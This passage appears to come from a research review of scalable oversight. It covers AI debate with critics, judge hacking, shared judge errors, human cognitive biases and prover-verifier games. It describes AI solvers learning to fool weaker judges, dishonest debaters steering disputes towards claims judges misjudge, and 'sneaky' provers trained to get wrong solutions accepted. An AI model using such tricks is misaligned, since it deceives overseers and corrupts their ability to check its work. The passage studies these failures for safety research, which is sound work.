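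Wells and colleagues call their results "signs of life." The comparison used a single random seed, and they had put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems and that the experiment restricted how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, which left more room to learn, and this may be one reason their judge held up. The word limit may be another, and no experiment has separated the two.

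Earlier results are also mixed. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported that training models to debate had not made judges significantly more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that such training improved judges' accuracy on questions about long stories, in debates where each debater had to defend an assigned answer.

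Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, avoided the expense of training by generating many answers and keeping the one the judge rated highest. More rounds of debate reduced judge hacking, as in Kenton and colleagues' test with a weakened judge. But improving the critic as well as the solver made no clear difference, whereas Kenton and colleagues needed a critic that trained alongside the solver. The results could differ because picking the best of many answers can only find tricks the model already uses occasionally, while training can gradually build new ones that a fixed critic can't adapt to.

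### When a critic has something to add

Training with a critic can work only if the critic improves the judge's verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky and colleagues, tested whether a critic does so, without training any models. A stronger model wrote a program or answered a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the result, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. For comparison, the stronger model also defended its answer with no critic present.

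The scores in the table below are macro-F1, the average of how well the judge identified right answers and how well it identified wrong ones.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
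| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, even though the stronger model solved more of the problems.

Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. This kind of improvement is more useful for training because, as Elasky and colleagues point out, accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

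The judges also behaved differently. In the successful pairs, they treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the unsuccessful pairs, they checked less once a critic had spoken and tended to report its disagreement as if it were testimony. Both differences appeared together, so we can't tell from five pairs which one matters more. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds mathematics problems and describes the dividing line between success and failure as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

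This minimum suggests that a critic can't make up for every weakness in a judge. A person who doesn't know the field may be able to tell only that the critic disagrees. The critic is then just a second opinion, and the person is back to choosing between experts.

### Errors that more judges can't fix

More votes can cancel out independent mistakes, but they make a shared mistake look more certain. On a question that misleads 70% of judges, a majority vote of eleven randomly chosen judges will be wrong 92% of the time.

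*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* states the distinction formally. It represents the human judge as a function

H: X → ΔY

where X is the set of questions and ΔY the set of probability distributions over answers, since a person may answer the same question differently on different days. Asking often enough evens out that variation but not a systematic error in H, so a method of supervision has to be safe despite such errors.

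Debate makes this harder, because the debaters influence which question the judge answers. *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues, in Carro and colleagues' summary, that systematic errors by judges could let a dishonest debater win. In a recursive debate, the AIs narrow their dispute to one small claim, so a dishonest debater would try to steer it towards a claim that judges tend to get wrong. A judge who is right about 99% of such claims could still pick the wrong winner in most debates if the dishonest debater can find the other 1%. Nearly every experiment reports average accuracy, which is a poor measure of this danger.

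Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose juries as a possible defence, as long as the members have different blind spots. Tests by Carro and colleagues support that condition. Increasing AI panels from three judges to seven did not significantly raise accuracy under any voting or discussion rule. When every judge was a copy of the same model and most had received the same false belief, voting preserved the error.

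People have shared weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people read debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy, but left the evidence in the story unchanged. Verdicts moved towards the side using the trick by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

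None of the four tricks had a significant effect by itself. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one language model, so the rhetoric in an ordinary debate might be less effective. But training also selects for whatever sways the judge, and it can cover far more variations than the 64 rewritten debates in this experiment.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. One of its assumptions is that people will reward correct answers often enough across the questions they will face. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name biased judgement and limited expertise as two of five bottlenecks in human supervision. They want cognitive scientists to study these directly, since better learning algorithms won't remove them.

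### Training answers to be easy to check

Another approach leaves the judge weak and changes the answers. In a prover–verifier game, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues describe it in *FindTheFlaws*, a capable "prover" must write solutions that a less capable "verifier" can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school mathematics problems. Their training repeated three steps:

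1. A small verifier learns to predict whether solutions are right, using the true answers.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write right solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

The verifier then learns from the sneaky prover's latest tricks, so it becomes harder to fool with each round. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the judge stayed the same and only its opponents improved.

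Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, even though the training had used only a small model as the checker. But training a model only for correctness made its solutions harder to follow, and OpenAI reported that people made nearly twice as many errors when checking them. Making solutions easier to check also reduced performance, as the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness.

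People also became worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions. The game therefore produces both a model that is easier to check and one that is better at fooling people, and a developer needs the true answers to tell them apart during training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* makes the related point that these games reward clear reasoning more than true conclusions.

The method is therefore most useful where someone has the true answers for a set of training problems but users will ask about new ones. Checking these solutions takes no more than school mathematics and a few minutes, so the people in the experiment lacked time more than knowledge. A clearer medical explanation might likewise help a hurried doctor but still leave a patient unable to judge it.

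### From model judges to people outside their field

The experiments with critics used model judges and problems with one correct answer. A critic can often expose a mistake in algebra within 100 words, and the judge can redo the step. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasion to be harder to tell from sound reasoning when the answer depends on judgement or nobody can verify it, as is true of many questions about law, medicine and policy.

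Their judge and solver also came from the same family of models. People and models have different blind spots, so a solver trained to please a model judge might learn tricks that a person would see through at once. One such trick is probably commentary pretending that someone has already approved the solution. A claim that makes a model judge suspicious could just as easily look ordinary to a novice. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but often not models, which is another reason to expect the two to respond differently to training.

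People can't take the model judge's place either, because each solution received eight verdicts over a long run of training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than anyone could read in time. They expect today's models to judge the next generation while people write the rules, audit samples and revise the procedure. An auditor without the true answers would have to notice that the judge's standards had slipped, which in the mathematics experiments could be detected only by checking against the true answers.

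A lower error rate benefits ordinary users, but the number of errors that get past them also depends on how well they can spot those that remain. Kenton and colleagues' judge stayed reliable with a critic's help, whereas the user of the finished model sees the solver's answer without the critic. The model's remaining errors survived training against both a judge and a critic, so they could be harder for a person to spot than a cruder model's errors. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Wells and colleagues tested this. Of the training experiments described here, only those by Wen and colleagues and by Kirchner and colleagues measured how well people could check the results. Their findings were opposite because Wen and colleagues rewarded approval alone, while Kirchner and colleagues also used whether the answer was correct.
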